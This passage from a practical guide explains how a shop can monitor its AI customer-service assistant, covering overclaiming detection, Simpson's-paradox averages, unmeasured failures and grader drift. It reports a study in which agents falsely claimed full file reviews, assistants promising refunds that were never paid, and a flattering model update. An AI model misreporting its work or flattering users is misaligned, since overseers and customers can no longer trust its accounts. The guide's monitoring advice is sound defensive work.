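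Newer agents still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model, so the 67.9% figure is, if anything, too low. Reviewing files differs from paying refunds, but the same method applies to both because it compares the agent's claim with the record of its actions.

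The shop can do the same with a nightly query that lists each order for which the assistant promised money but the payment system shows no matching refund. The query needs no model and covers all conversations, though it misses promises in unusual wording. It also can't find a wrongful refusal, because the chat and the payment records both show that no money moved.

Letting customers see the payment record might help too. In Advani's telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result, false claims made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% in airline conversations. That is a single subject with 15 false claims, so the difference could have other causes.

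### Misleading averages

Suppose a bank delay in November brings the shop a flood of simple questions about where refunds have got to.

| Customers | October conversations | October pass rate | November conversations | November pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking where a refund is | 10,000 | 95% | 16,000 | 93% |
| Claiming damage | 10,000 | 75% | 4,000 | 70% |
| All | 20,000 | 85% | 20,000 | 88.4% |

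The assistant got worse for both groups, yet the overall pass rate rose by 3.4 points because more of the customers had easy questions. The quickest check is to recalculate November's rate with October's mix in a spreadsheet, which gives 81.5%. This corrects only for groups that the shop has thought to separate. If damage claims about furniture replaced claims about lamps, this table wouldn't show it. Splitting the data more finely raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a "significant" change by luck.

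Averages over requests can also hide how many people a fault reaches. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Even if every misdirected request had received a bad reply, the pass rate would at first have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. But about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. At a constant 0.8% risk per message, a user would have a 30% chance of this happening at least once in about 44 messages. The actual risk was less even, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some users were affected repeatedly.

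A second chart showing the share of users with at least one failed conversation would make such a fault easier to see. The chart requires a stable ID for each user, and it still won't show the cause. In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code affected different users on different dates, and Anthropic says their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

### Failures that nobody thought to measure

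Suppose a customer asks whether the cracked lamp is safe to use until the new one arrives, and the assistant recommends taping it. The refund is correct and the customer says thanks. The shop's rubric has no questions about electrical safety, so the conversation passes.

Companies with far more resources have had the same problem. Another of Anthropic's faults in August 2025 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, and Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters afterwards. When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, it was already researching emotional reliance but hadn't made that work part of its release checks. Its existing measures didn't cover the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI later said had become much more common than it was a year earlier.

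Somebody at the shop should therefore read 50 random conversations a week without a rubric and write down anything odd. If a new kind of failure occurs in 2% of conversations, the reader has a 64% chance of seeing it in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. If it occurs in one conversation in a thousand, the chance within four weeks is only 18%. The reader also has to recognise the problem, and somebody who knows about refunds may miss a mistake about wiring.

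Giving users an easy way to report problems can catch some of the failures that the reader misses. Anthropic credits the spring 2026 repairs to people who used Claude Code's feedback command or posted examples that others could reproduce. In the 2025 case, its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so reports also gave the engineers conversations to examine. Reports can take time to prompt an investigation, though. Complaints began in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late that month.

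### Trends caused by a new grader or prompt

The pass rate on a dashboard can rise just because the shop replaced its grader. To check for this, the shop can keep 200 old replies and run the current grader on them every week. The replies never change, so if their pass rate jumps from 85% to 89%, the grader caused the change. Grading costs $0.015 per reply, or $3 a week. This check won't show whether a new prompt has changed the grader's error rates, because measuring those still requires labels on new replies.

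Small changes in a score are not very reliable, even when the grader stays the same. Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 versions of agents, and their main grader's ranking nearly matched the ranking by real success rate. But when two versions' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the grader scored the worse one higher in 31% of pairs. Averaging four graders' scores gave the same error rate because the graders tended to make the same mistakes. Some of these errors may come from noise in the measured success rates, since versions that close are hard to rank by any method. Still, most prompt edits at the shop will change the success rate by about 10 points or less.

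A trend is even harder to explain when two changes are released on the same day. Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short to Claude Code on 16 April 2026, the day it released a new model, Opus 4.7, so a chart of quality before and after that date would have combined their effects. Anthropic separated the effects by removing lines from the prompt and testing both the new model and its predecessor, and it found the same drop in quality in both.

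The shop can avoid most of this work by changing one thing at a time and marking each change on the chart. It can also run a small A/B test by keeping a random 5% of customers on the old prompt for a month. With about 1,000 conversations in that group, the margin of error on its pass rate is around two points, so the test can detect a five-point rise but not a one-point rise.
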